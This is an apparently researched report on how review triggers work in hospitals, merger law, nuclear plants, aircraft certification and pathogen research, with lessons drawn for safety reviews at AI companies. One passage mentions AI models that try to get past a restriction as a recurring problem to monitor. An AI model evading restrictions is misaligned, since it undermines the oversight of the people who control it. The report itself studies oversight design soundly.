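Hospitals have combined fixed limits with staff judgement for about thirty years, and researchers have studied the results. A patient on an ordinary ward often shows warning signs in the hours before a cardiac arrest. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed them called a junior doctor, who might then call a senior one. In the 1990s some Australian hospitals began to let nurses call a medical emergency team directly, as soon as a patient met any criterion on a list. The team usually included a doctor and a nurse skilled in critical care.

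### The MERIT trial

In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams (12) or carry on as before (11). They collected data for two months, trained staff in the team hospitals for four months, and then measured results for six months, according to a later analysis, *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*.

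Most of the criteria were fixed. Nurses were to call the team if a patient took fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, had a pulse below 40 or above 140, or had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90. A sudden drop in alertness or repeated seizures also counted. Under the one discretionary criterion, a nurse could call if seriously worried about the patient.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals | Team hospitals |
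|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome (any of the three events below) | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls almost tripled, but patients did only slightly better. The p-value for the main outcome was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would occur 64 percent of the time if the teams made no difference.

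Staff often did not act on the criteria. In the team hospitals, they called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. These hospitals had 611 unplanned intensive care admissions, and staff had recorded a criterion more than 15 minutes beforehand in 313 of them (51 percent). The criteria therefore identified about half of these patients, but staff both recorded a criterion and called the team for only about 15 percent (0.51 × 0.30). Better criteria would not have helped the patients who had already met the existing ones.

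In many other cases nobody had taken the measurements. Staff had a complete record of blood pressure, pulse and breathing from the 15 minutes before an event in only 19 percent of cases. A threshold can't trigger a response if nobody measures the quantity it applies to, whether that is a patient's breathing rate or an AI model's score on a cyberattack test.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't prove that the teams were useless. Its planners expected about 3 percent of patients to suffer one of the three events and wanted enough patients to detect a fall to 2.1 percent, but the actual rate was below 0.7 percent. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from the baseline period in the two groups combined. A hospital that compared only its own figures from before and after it introduced a team would probably have credited the team with the improvement.

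Some researchers blame the small number of calls in MERIT. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* covers one hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff, compared with four months in MERIT. Its staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate, and long-term deaths fell. But patients recovering from major surgery may need the team more often, so the two rates are not quite comparable.

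The timing of calls may matter too. In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, a reanalysis of the MERIT data, each 10 percent increase in the proportion of early calls was associated with 2.2 fewer cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. That is a large difference for hospitals with only about 13 to 16 arrests per 10,000. But hospitals where nurses call early may be better run in other ways, and the researchers saw no such link for unplanned intensive care admissions.

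The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams* reports that more than 80 percent of calls in the team hospitals had no connection with a cardiac arrest or unexpected death, compared with half in the control hospitals. It is hard to tell from this how many of the extra calls were false alarms, since the count includes both patients who were never in danger and patients who may have avoided an arrest because the team came.

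Despite the result, all 12 hospitals that had introduced teams still had them in 2007, according to *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand*, and five of the 11 control hospitals had added one by 2005.

### Why nurses hold back

Fear of criticism is one reason staff do not make these calls. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a review of interview research, describes ward nurses who worry about making an "incorrect" call, particularly if they have little experience or an emergency team has been dismissive. Staff also tend to follow the old hierarchy and call the patient's own doctor first. Some nurses interviewed for *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf* were unsure whether others would consider their reason for calling appropriate.

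MERIT suggests that a fixed limit is not enough protection for nurses, even though they can point to a number if anyone complains. A hospital can instead take the decision away from the nurse. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a system in two ward areas of a British hospital that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1 percent) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5 percent). However, the study had no control group, and the control hospitals in MERIT improved without any new system.

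### "Worried" as a reason to call

*Analysis of medical emergency team calls comparing subjective to "objective" call criteria* (2009) examined 3,194 calls at six hospitals over 12 months. Nurses gave "worried", the vaguest criterion, as the reason for 29 percent of the calls, more than any other single criterion. According to a summary of the research on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, these patients generally had better outcomes.

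Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, sorted 4,634 calls at a private hospital in São Paulo by what had prompted them:

| Reason for the call | Calls | Patients moved to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal signs only | 1,574 (34%) | 50% |
| Worry and abnormal signs | 1,797 (39%) | 37% |
| Worry only | 1,263 (27%) | 40% |

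About 505 patients went to intensive care after a call based on worry alone (1,263 × 0.40). A hospital that used only measured limits would not have sent the team to any of them at that point. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worry may reduce transfers by bringing help earlier, but patients with normal signs may also have been less ill to begin with. They acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

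The study also looked at an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal signs. Six hours before the call, fewer than 5 percent of patients in each group had a score above 5, the usual threshold for high risk. The score may have risen later, but it gave little advance warning.

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured how accurate nurses' worry was as a sign of deterioration in patients at the Mayo Clinic. Nurses rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed, over 31,159 patient-shifts. They flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 77 percent of them. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the rest. A patient's chance of being transferred to intensive care was 0.15 percent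 on an ordinary day and 5.8 percent after a rating of 4.

These figures probably overstate the nurses' accuracy a little. The reviewers examined cases that nurses had flagged, so they could easily miss a deterioration that no nurse noticed and that passed without an emergency. A worried nurse also usually called a doctor or other clinician, who might then arrange a transfer, so the rating partly predicted transfers that it had helped cause.

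*Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies, and in seven of them nurses became worried before the vital signs worsened. The review sorts the reasons for worry into ten indicators. Several are concrete, such as noisy breathing, agitation or a patient who isn't recovering as expected, while the last is knowing that something is wrong without being able to explain it. Douw and colleagues hoped that such a list would help less experienced nurses put their concerns into words. They considered it unclear whether patients do better when hospitals include worry among the calling criteria.

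Some hospitals count worry as a trigger only when the patient also has abnormal signs, so they lose the early warning that makes worry valuable. An AI company would make the same mistake if it ignored an engineer's concern unless a bad test score accompanied it.

Nurses seldom act on their worry about a patient without other evidence, even when they record it. In *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, nurses recorded worry 605 times when a patient's vital signs were normal, about 3 percent of all normal measurements. They called the attending physician in only 62 of these cases. More than half of the calls led to necessary treatment, which suggests the nurses were waiting for too much certainty, though nobody knows how many of the other 543 cases also needed a doctor.

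*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (2024) reports the effect of adding nurses' ratings of their worry to a standard early warning score. The combination had a higher "net benefit" in predicting serious events than the score alone. Net benefit gives credit for correct alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones.

### The filtered alert at Kaiser Permanente

A computer can apply fixed limits to every patient, so alerts don't depend on whether staff fear criticism, but it may produce far more alerts than anyone can read. Gentil and colleagues cite a comparison of five early warning scores in which automated alerts without a professional's assessment would have led to over a million false alerts.

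Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, put a nurse between the computer and the ward. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how the system worked in its hospitals in Northern California:

1. Every hour, a statistical model used each patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours.
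2. If the risk reached 8 percent, a specially trained nurse working remotely received an alert and read the patient's chart. Ward staff did not see the alert.
3. The remote nurse contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. Rapid-response nurses had no regular patients of their own.
4. The remote nurse then followed the case to make sure that staff did what the programme required.

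The model was a fairly strict screen. It produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about ten a day in a hospital with 350, and caught only 49 percent of deteriorations.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals on different dates between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues calculated the same score for patients in hospitals that did not have the system yet, so they could compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients who would have triggered one. Within 30 days, 15.8 percent of patients with the system had died, compared with 20.4 percent of those without it. After adjustment for age, illness and general trends over time, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

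The estimated difference of 3.8 percentage points means one death avoided for roughly every 26 hospital stays with an alert, or about 520 deaths avoided a year. The researchers also checked whether the system had drawn attention away from other patients, and found that those who never triggered an alert were no more likely to die than before.

A strict screen that missed half of the deteriorations still seems to have saved many lives, which fits the theoretical model of reviewer overload.

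The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because Kaiser chose the order in which most hospitals joined for practical reasons. Escobar and colleagues also could not identify which changes in care had helped or rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. They contrast their results with two earlier studies. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. Bedoya and colleagues automated a standard early warning score, which ward nurses largely ignored, and found no change in deaths. Kaiser's remote nurses may explain the difference, although Kaiser also had a better model and a well-staffed response team.

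### Newer trials of AI-based alerts

CONCERN, a system developed by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, detects nurses' worry without asking them. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a machine-learning model uses how often and when nurses assess a patient to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. For example, a nurse who starts checking a patient every half hour instead of every four hours is probably concerned, even if she has told nobody.

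A randomised trial tested CONCERN in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital death rates of 0.55 percent in units with the system and 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is better evidence than Kaiser's because units were randomly assigned to use the system. CONCERN also avoids the main problem in MERIT because it conveys a nurse's judgement to other people without the nurse having to make a call.

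An AI company could try something similar with its own records. If engineers repeatedly rerun a test, read far more of a model's output than usual, or keep stopping its jobs, they may have a concern they have not reported. Nobody has shown that this would work, and engineers who knew about it might change their habits.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI system read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physicians about patients with a high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. The warnings went directly to the physicians, so alerts can help without a remote nurse to filter them, at least when they concern a specific patient and go to someone who can act.

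### Mergers that no longer needed a notice

Companies that want to merge may have a strong reason to keep a deal just under a threshold, whereas nurses have no such reason to keep a patient's pulse under a limit. Before 1976, American antitrust authorities often learned of mergers from the newspapers. Companies merged quietly and hoped that by the time anyone noticed, it would be impractical to separate them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act then required companies to notify the government before merging and wait for a review. It exempted most deals because of their size, since legislators believed that only very large mergers could do enough harm to need review.

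According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, the minimum deal size for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, so a company that bought a competitor for $30 million no longer had to tell the authorities. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change to measure the effect of notification. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how newly exempt deals changed after 2001 with how other deals changed over the same period, so that a general boom or slump in mergers does not distort the result.

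Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. A review trigger can therefore prevent harmful projects without anyone reviewing them, because people don't propose what they expect a reviewer to block. For the same reason, a company can't judge a relaxed trigger by applying it to last year's cases. If the relaxed trigger would have missed 3 of last year's 10 hazardous changes, it may miss more next year, because teams will learn what they can launch without review.

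In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objected that Wollmann had not shown how the extra mergers affected competition. The objection was fair, since a merger between two small rivals may be harmless or even make them more efficient.

In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied about 4,000 changes of ownership among American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Roughly half were large enough that the companies had to notify antitrust authorities. When a reportable deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, the authorities forced the companies to sell clinics in nearly 90 percent of cases. For exempt deals the rate was close to zero, even when a single owner ended up with every clinic in the area.

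Exempt deals that greatly reduced competition lowered dialysis patients' survival rate by 2 percentage points from 86 percent and raised their hospitalisation rate by 4 points from 64 percent. The government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality, and an owner without rivals has less reason to maintain it.

The size threshold failed here because it measured the wrong quantity. A town might have two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each, and patients who need treatment several times a week can't travel far. Merging the two clinics is a tiny deal by national standards, but it eliminates competition in the town. Compute thresholds for AI models also measure the wrong quantity.

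Wollmann estimates that if all the dialysis deals had required notification, the benefits would have been about $2.1 billion and the cost to the government $10 million. The calculation depends on a model of how clinics and regulators behave, and it leaves out the companies' own costs. If those had come to $200 million, the benefits would still have been about ten times the total cost. The estimated cost to the government is low partly because companies would have stopped proposing the worst deals. Wollmann recommends a simpler form for small deals, which would inform the authorities without burdening the companies much.

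### Deals priced just below the threshold

Some companies also change a deal to keep it under the threshold. If companies ignored the threshold, the number of deals would change smoothly across it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold.

These deals tended to have contract terms that made it easier to negotiate a lower official value. Suppose the threshold is $50 million and the buyer is willing to pay $53 million. The buyer could pay $48 million at once, offer the seller's managers well-paid jobs, and promise a further payment if sales reach a target. The seller gets much the same benefit, but the parties can argue that the deal is worth less than $50 million.

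After such deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose for both the buyers and their competitors. This suggests that the mergers weakened competition, because the competitors would probably have lost business if the mergers had only made the buyers more efficient.

Unreported mergers can cause harm even when no one has manipulated the price to stay below the reporting threshold. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, by Aggarwal and Baxamusa, found that unreported purchases of publicly traded companies, whose price is hard to disguise, were followed by less research spending and fewer patents than reported mergers, and by greater concentration in the industry. Some of that may reflect other differences between small and large deals. But the results suggest that an AI developer that stops its teams from gaming a threshold will still miss hazards that fall below it without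 any gaming.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

Hospitals can set a threshold from experience because they see many similar patients. Kaiser built its model from 649,418 hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. No AI company has data on thousands of catastrophes, and nobody can calculate the level of cyberattack skill that corresponds to an 8 percent risk of disaster. Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories are a closer comparison in this respect, because their worst accidents are also rare. A company could still use Kaiser's method for smaller, more frequent problems, such as models that try to get past a restriction or updates that staff have to withdraw.

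A nurse's worry about a patient is probably more reliable than an engineer's worry about a model. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that people develop this kind of judgement through repeated observation and rapid, consistent feedback. A nurse sees hundreds of patients and usually learns within a day or two whether she was right. An engineer who feels uneasy about a new model may never find out, especially if the company changes the model or nobody misuses it. Staff who handle monitoring alerts are better placed to develop this judgement, because they can often establish within the hour what a model was doing.

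The reluctance to call for help should carry over more directly, since it comes from hierarchy and fear of criticism, which aren't peculiar to medicine. It may well be worse at AI companies, because an unnecessary safety review can delay a launch by weeks. An unnecessary call to a patient's bedside takes up little of a team's time, so hospitals can accept worry as a sufficient reason to call. An AI company could copy this by offering any worried employee an hour with a safety specialist, who would then decide whether the case needs a full review.

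The merger results come from an outside regulator policing companies it can't see into. A safety team, by contrast, works for the same company as the people it reviews and can search their launch records and access logs, so it should be much harder to hide a project from it. But the American authorities made merging companies sell clinics whether or not their executives agreed, whereas a safety team usually answers to the executives who want the launch. An AI company may therefore find it easier to detect an unreported change than to stop it.

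Teams inside a company can still be tempted to stay just under a limit. Logged training compute is hard to understate, but an estimated efficiency gain or a team's own questionnaire answers are easier to skew, as is the price of a deal with contingent payments.

A company can look for such behaviour with Kepler and colleagues' test. Suppose a questionnaire sends every change that scores 50 or more to review and, based on the scores on either side, the company expects about 100 changes a year to score between 45 and 49. Random variation would normally keep the number within about 20 of that, so 140 would be strong evidence that teams are adjusting their answers. If the company expected only 10 changes in that range, 14 could easily be chance. The test therefore suits small product changes, which are numerous, but would reveal almost nothing about the handful of flagship models a developer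 trains each year.

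## Investigations and audits in nuclear power, aviation and pathogen research

Serious accidents in nuclear power, aviation and pathogen research are too rare for statistics like those hospitals keep. But when something goes wrong, official investigators can read the internal paperwork and question the people who wrote it, which outsiders can seldom do at AI companies. In all three fields, the people who want to make or fund a change usually decide first whether anyone else has to review it.

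### The rule for changing a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants partly on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the calculations showing that it could withstand them. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets operators change a plant without the NRC's approval, within limits defined mostly by reference to the report.

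The operator's staff first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a safety function or the analysis behind it. If it could, they write an evaluation against eight criteria. The current wording is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online code of regulations. The operator needs a licence amendment, and therefore a review by the NRC, if the change would do any of the following:

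- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report analyses
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from a method of analysis that the report describes.

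A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, also needs an amendment.

Each reactor's operator screens about 475 changes a year but writes evaluations of only about five, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). The NRC reviews a change in advance only if the operator concludes that it must ask for approval. Operators nationwide complete about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, so the NRC could hardly read them all.

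"More than a minimal increase" is a discretionary trigger. The NRC adopted it in 1999 to let operators make changes that have little effect on safety. One inspector told the inspector general's staff that the phrase should have a specific value, and an NRC branch chief said operators and the NRC routinely disagreed about how to interpret the guidance.

The baseline can also drift, because operators compare each change with the updated report, which includes changes they have already approved themselves. As the rule is worded, a series of minimal increases could add up to a large one, as with the twelve monthly updates to a fine-tuned model.

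The criterion on methods of analysis can require a review when an operator changes how it shows that the plant is safe, even if the plant looks no more dangerous. The AI companies' main triggers have no close equivalent. A similar rule at an AI company would require a review of a new cyberattack test before staff could use it to clear a model.

### San Onofre's new steam generators

Southern California Edison replaced the four steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tubes keep radioactive water away from the rest of the plant. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. It also had a different tube alloy and redesigned supports to limit vibration.

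In its screening, Edison identified three matters for a written evaluation, all changes in calculation methods. One was the use of a different computer program to calculate stresses. In the evaluation, Edison marked the seven criteria on physical changes as not applicable and answered no to the one on methods. It obtained amendments for related technical specifications, such as the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes, but replaced the generators themselves without an amendment.

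On January 31, 2012, a tube in one of the Unit 3 generators leaked after 11 months of operation, and Edison shut the reactor down. More than 100 tubes in that unit had worn against their neighbours, and eight later failed pressure tests. The leak exposed a member of the public to an estimated 0.00005 millirem of radiation, one two-millionth of the annual limit. The financial damage was large. Edison had expected to spend about $680 million on the replacement project, and it retired both reactors in June 2013.

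*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) traces the tube wear to a design error. Conditions inside the generators were more severe than the designers expected, and the flow of steam and water shook the tubes until they hit each other.

### What the inspector general found in the screening

NRC inspectors had examined Edison's paperwork in 2009 without finding a problem. Every three years, they looked at 12 to 25 changes that an operator had screened out and 6 to 12 that it had evaluated. The inspector assigned to the steam generators was on roughly his second such inspection and spent two or three days on the file.

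The NRC Office of the Inspector General later compared the file with San Onofre's safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes in methods of analysis that the screening did not list. The NRC replied that it lacked the information to say whether Edison should have listed them. Some might have needed no evaluation. The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment.

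An NRC specialist who reviewed the file after the leak also missed the 14 changes. He checked that the changes in Edison's evaluation appeared in the safety analysis report, but not whether Edison's file included all the changes in the report.

Another gap was closer to the cause of the leak. The NRC's later inspectors traced the design error to the modelling of flow inside the new generators, but San Onofre's report had never described how flow was modelled in the old ones. An inspector on the team explained that Edison could not, in the legal sense, have departed from a method the report did not contain. Even a perfect screener would therefore have had no reason to refer the flow model under the criterion on methods.

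The NRC did little to keep these reports complete. Its project managers were supposed to review each update within 90 days. The inspector general's staff checked 21 recent updates and found that the managers had reviewed five on time and taken more than a year to review nine. Two project managers said the work was a low priority. A trigger that depends on a baseline document will miss changes if nobody maintains the document.

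The inspector general also criticised how the NRC settled a dispute about one of the computer programs. Under the rule, an operator can switch to another method without an amendment if the NRC has approved that method for the "intended application". NRC staff accepted the switch because other plants had used the program in "similar applications". The regional office defended this decision by citing an earlier approval at a Texas plant, but two of the agency's specialists in the rule thought the staff should have kept the question open.

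### Would a full review have caught the fault?

Senior NRC officials disagreed about this. The former head of the regional office called the design "basically unlicensable". He thought reviewers would have questioned Edison's limit on the void fraction, the share of the flow that is steam. Edison accepted up to 95 percent, and no other plant went above 90. His former deputy also believed the NRC would have rejected the design.

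The acting head of the NRC's reactor office and the region's current deputy administrator both doubted that a full review would have caught the fault. The deputy said that an operator tells the NRC which model it used and what value it got, and the reviewers may simply accept the result. In that case, an amendment would have involved more people, but none of them would have found the error.

Both arguments are plausible. A fresh reader is likely to notice a limit far outside the industry's normal range but could easily miss an error in a supplier's computer code. However, everyone who gave an opinion already knew that the tubes had failed and which number to look at.

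Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule was still adequate, including for large replacements, and that the faults in the screening were "tangential" to the cause. They thought Edison should have found the error when it checked the design, a step required before applying the rule. They also judged that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with the rule, though five months earlier the inspector general had found no assurance of that. Dapas ran the regional office whose inspections the inspector general had criticised, so their conclusions are partly an agency's defence of its own work.

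The agency promised more training for inspectors, guidance on listing every relevant change in the screening, and procedures to flag major modifications that might need technical experts before the plant restarts.

The record of other plants, which the NRC's defenders could also cite, can't show whether full review is needed to prevent failures. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced steam generators under the rule, most with good results, and six had done so after a licence amendment, with no failures. If one failure in 53 were the true rate without an amendment, six replacements would produce only about 0.1 failures on average, so six without a failure would be likely even if full review made no difference.

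The NRC now plans to relax the rule. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to let operators use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for checking their models could also change some methods without the NRC review now required. Figures would make the "minimal" test easier to apply consistently, but they would come from the operator's own models, and at San Onofre the model was wrong. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

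### How Boeing classified MCAS

Aircraft manufacturers propose a severity rating for each possible failure, and a more severe rating triggers deeper review of the system. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a "major" failure reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

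Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing rated the hazard of an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement or the several alarms that would come with it.

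Because the rating was only "major", Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analysis that a higher rating would have required. MCAS could therefore rely on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees and acted only at high speed. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The rating stayed the same. An FAA spokesman later told the *New York Times* that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise.

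The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. By November 2016, Boeing employees were doing most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, up from 28 of 87 at first.

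How a system was labeled also affected its review, as with GPT-4.1. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, Boeing staff worried at a 2013 meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests agreed.

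Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

### Changes to delegated certification

The official reports on the MAX disagree about fuller review, much as the NRC's managers did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS, and that this might have revealed the danger. But Indonesia's accident investigators found that relying on a single sensor had met all certification requirements, because the assumptions about pilots behind the rating were consistent with industry guidelines. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary doubted that certifying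 the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

A better trigger alone might not have been enough, because reviewers who shared Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react could have reassessed the more powerful MCAS and kept the same rating.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the decision on that feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and report later changes to it. This information includes details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The disclosure requirement for these systems is close to a fixed trigger, because engineers can agree far more easily on whether software moves a control surface than on whether a failure would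 be major. The FAA also approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf.

In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rules on system safety assessments to make them more consistent across an aircraft's systems. An expert panel set up by Congress reported the same year that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit and reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against its members, although some remained, for example in decisions about pay and furloughs. New definitions in the rules can't remove this incentive problem, because the manufacturer still sets the engineers' pay.

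### Research "reasonably anticipated" to create a pandemic pathogen

American policy on pathogen research used a forecast to trigger review. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could probably spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. If proposed work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, the funding agency had to refer the proposal to a department-level committee before funding it.

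In practice, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did most of the screening. Only three projects had reached the committee by January 2023, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the framework.

The GAO criticised the department for not defining "reasonably anticipated". Agencies could interpret the phrase differently, so risky proposals might not reach the committee. The GAO recommended that the department work with the agencies to develop and document a standard. The small number of referrals does not by itself show that the screening failed, because very few proposals may have involved such pathogens. The framework did not require anyone to check a sample of the proposals that NIH staff did not refer.

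In a disputed project, the NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff did not refer the project because they decided that the work was not reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pathogen. However, they required the researchers to stop and tell the agency at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

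That fixed trigger for reopening the question was sensible, but it still led to a dispute. In October 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report and that the NIH had raised no concern. The health department's inspector general found in January 2023 that the next annual report had arrived almost two years late and that the NIH had not followed up properly. The NIH says that the viruses in these experiments were too distant genetically to have become the one that causes COVID-19. The condition set a numerical threshold, but it relied on the researchers to report their own results and the agency to read them.

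### The 2024 policy and the order to replace it

In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that defined "reasonably anticipated", which had previously been left undefined. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". It can therefore count even if the researcher doesn't expect to achieve it, but not if it is technically possible and highly unlikely. Two experts could still disagree about whether a 2 percent chance is trivial.

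The policy covered more pathogens because they no longer had to be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. The lead researcher made the first assessment. A committee then checked it, though the committee belonged to the researcher's institution, which wanted the grant. The funding agency then decided whether to refer the project to its department. Researchers had to keep reassessing their work as it went on.

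The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defines this as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have significant consequences for society. Deciding which consequences are significant takes a good deal of judgement, and researchers who misjudge them risk losing federal funding for up to five years.

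The NIH asked researchers to review their own projects and report any that might qualify. *Nature* reported that summer that the agency had identified more than 40 and was asking scientists to suspend work. The earlier framework had sent three projects to the committee in about five years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the order covers more kinds of research and the agency reviewed existing grants as well as new proposals. Even so, changing the wording and the penalty for missing a case increased the number of flagged projects more than tenfold, with no comparable change in the research itself. Some of those projects were probably false alarms, and scientists had to stop work on them.

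The order's deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement policy. Laboratories had spent a year preparing for one set of definitions and then had to follow a broader one that officials had not yet explained in detail.

### Who screened, and who checked

| | Nuclear plants | Boeing 737 MAX | Pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screened | The operator | Boeing, partly through employees acting for the FAA | Funding agency staff; researchers first under the 2024 policy |
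| Main discretionary wording | "More than a minimal increase" | "Major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic" | "Reasonably anticipated" |
| Did later changes reopen the question? | Yes, but only if they affected what the safety report described | Not when Boeing increased MCAS's authority | Only by special condition in the EcoHealth case; routinely under the 2024 policy |
| Who checked cases that were screened out? | NRC inspectors, by small samples | Nobody effectively rechecked the MCAS rating | No routine check under the 2017 framework |

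As written, the nuclear rule is the strictest of the three. It has a written baseline and eight criteria, and inspectors look at a small sample of the changes that the operator screened out. At the average rate, a plant with two reactors carries out about 2,850 screenings in three years (475 × 2 × 3). In 2009 the inspectors at San Onofre looked at 15 changes that Edison had screened out, or about half a percent of that number. Inspectors also choose changes that seem important instead of drawing them at random, so their results can't show how often operators make mistakes. Even if the 15 had been a random sample with no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 20 percent, by the 3/n rule of thumb.

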